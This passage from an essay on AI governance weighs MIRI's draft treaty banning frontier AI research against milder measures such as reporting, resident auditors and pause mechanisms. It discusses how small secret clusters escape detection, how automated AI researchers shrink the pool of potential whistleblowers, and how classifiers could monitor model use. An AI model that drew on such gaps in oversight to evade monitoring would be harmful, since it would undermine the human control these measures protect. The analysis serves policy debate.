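Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. A government could use one to test ideas and run AI models that generate more, without being monitored. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Scher considers a cluster of eight effectively undetectable, and many useful experiments need no more than that.

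Inspections would help only if somebody knew where to look and was willing to request one. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

Fear of punishment may therefore limit research more than detection does. Scher guesses that if the research became a crime, effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. If progress were proportional to effort, the 4.2 years in the first table would become 42 years at 10% of the effort and about 420 years at 1%. Scher acknowledges that the guess is speculative, and progress would probably fall by less than effort because the remaining researchers would duplicate less of one another's work. But the guess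 suggests that a ban could slow progress a great deal even if some small clusters went undetected, much as nuclear controls have been useful without stopping every country.

### When the researchers are copies

Hopes of restricting AI research and checking compliance depend heavily on the research still needing people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the leading models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Governments could keep track of groups this size and offer their members other work. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs, so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills.

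An AI system that does research needs no salary and can't be interviewed about a past employer, and anyone with its weights can copy it. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match human experts at AI research, and if they cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

If an AI needs about 10¹⁷ FLOP to do a day of a researcher's work, the 16 H100s that the draft would leave unmonitored could do roughly 14,000 days' work every day at full speed. Even at a hundredth of that rate, they would do the work of more than 100 people. They would need a capable enough model, and any experiments would compete for the same chips. But a secret project that once needed 100 experts might need only a few people to run it. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the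 chance of at least one report would fall from 63% to a few percent.

Automating research also makes some checks easier to accept, because governments would face fewer legal and moral objections to reading everything an AI system writes than to reading a scientist's notes. Many companies already use classifiers to detect forbidden uses of their models, and they could fairly easily add AI research to those uses. It would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the classifiers cover every chip.

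The draft treaty was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running, so inspectors could focus on training. They warned that governments that waited until models could automate AI research would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive measures and might be impossible. Models now do part of that research with little supervision, so under a treaty that let companies keep running them, inspectors would already have to check what the models were doing.

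### Measures short of a ban

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare for rapid AI self-improvement without banning research now. Their group includes academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which would have to follow any resulting rules.

Their first proposal is standardised reporting to governments and outside auditors. Companies would report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. They would also report incidents involving models that they use only internally. Existing rules, such as those in California, New York and the European Union, either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure.

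Reports rely on the company's own figures, so Chan and colleagues also suggest that outsiders evaluate models before companies use them internally, or work inside companies as auditors or supervisors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978, and federal bank examiners are a similar precedent. Inspectors of AI research would have a harder job in one respect, because the research changes faster than a reactor's design, which stays nearly the same from month to month.

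Governments could also prepare ways to slow the research. They might require companies to show adequate safety measures before continuing, or limit how much their models' abilities can increase over a given period. Data centre operators and AI companies could work out in advance how to pause particular automated research workloads. A pause could take effect quickly because a few operators run the largest data centres. Deciding when to use it would be difficult, because a company that stopped for two months might lose its lead to one in another country.

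These measures and the MIRI treaty address partly different dangers. If the main danger is that a leading company will automate its research within two years and lose control of the result, auditors and a tested way to pause that research are suitable measures. They would do little about someone who, years later, needed only a small cluster and published methods to build a dangerous system. The treaty is meant to address both dangers, so it has to apply to many more people.

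MIRI's researchers have not been entirely consistent about smaller steps. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against measures that only preserve the option of stopping AI research later, because the situation may not become clearer in time. But the November 2025 report includes a staged plan that begins with American and Chinese declarations and later has the two countries notify each other of major training runs. The staged plan seems more realistic, since the report admits there is no political will for the full treaty.

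### Objections to banning research

**Surveillance.** The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers and monitor where they work. Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also have covered their whereabouts. Scher replies that automated checks could protect privacy by default and involve a human only when something looks wrong. Scher and colleagues add that without a research ban, governments would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, because these would become powerful enough to be dangerous. This is a good reply if the ban works, but if it only slows progress, governments might monitor researchers now and still have to monitor everyone else later.

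**Political abuse.** Scher lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the risks of these mechanisms. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that uses its powers to slow every company except a favoured one. MIRI answers that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how a researcher could resist a government that falsely called their work dangerous. The draft mentions narrow powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards but doesn't set out how they would work.

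**Vague boundaries.** Suppose someone finds a much faster way to multiply matrices. The result would be a theorem that could help a hospital's diagnostic software and also make large language models cheaper to train. Words like "significantly" and "dramatically" do not settle whether the discoverer may publish it. The draft would leave such cases to the technical body, much as an American agency decides what counts as secret nuclear weapons information. Scher suggests that researchers register their plans in advance, but notes that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to. A researcher facing prison would want to see a list of decided examples, and neither document provides one, so this objection is also unanswered.

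Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would mean giving up useful AI abilities, though people could keep using existing models and developing narrow applications. Chan and colleagues think rapid AI progress could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, so some people might die under a halt who would otherwise have lived. MIRI replies that even a 10% chance of human extinction outweighs these losses. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The strength of MIRI's reply depends on how much a halt would reduce that risk, which nobody has measured.

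**Free expression.** A ban on teaching and publishing would go further than most restrictions on science in democracies. The draft's precedents include secrecy orders on inventions, export rules on encryption and the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether that rule is constitutional. The speaker in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* warns that arms-control precedents don't prove that such a treaty would be normal or that people already know how to make it work. The draft suggests that governments start with funding and publication, since most researchers want legal, paid work. A government can stop funding research with little legal difficulty, but an American ban on publishing it would raise the constitutional question that the courts left open in 1979.
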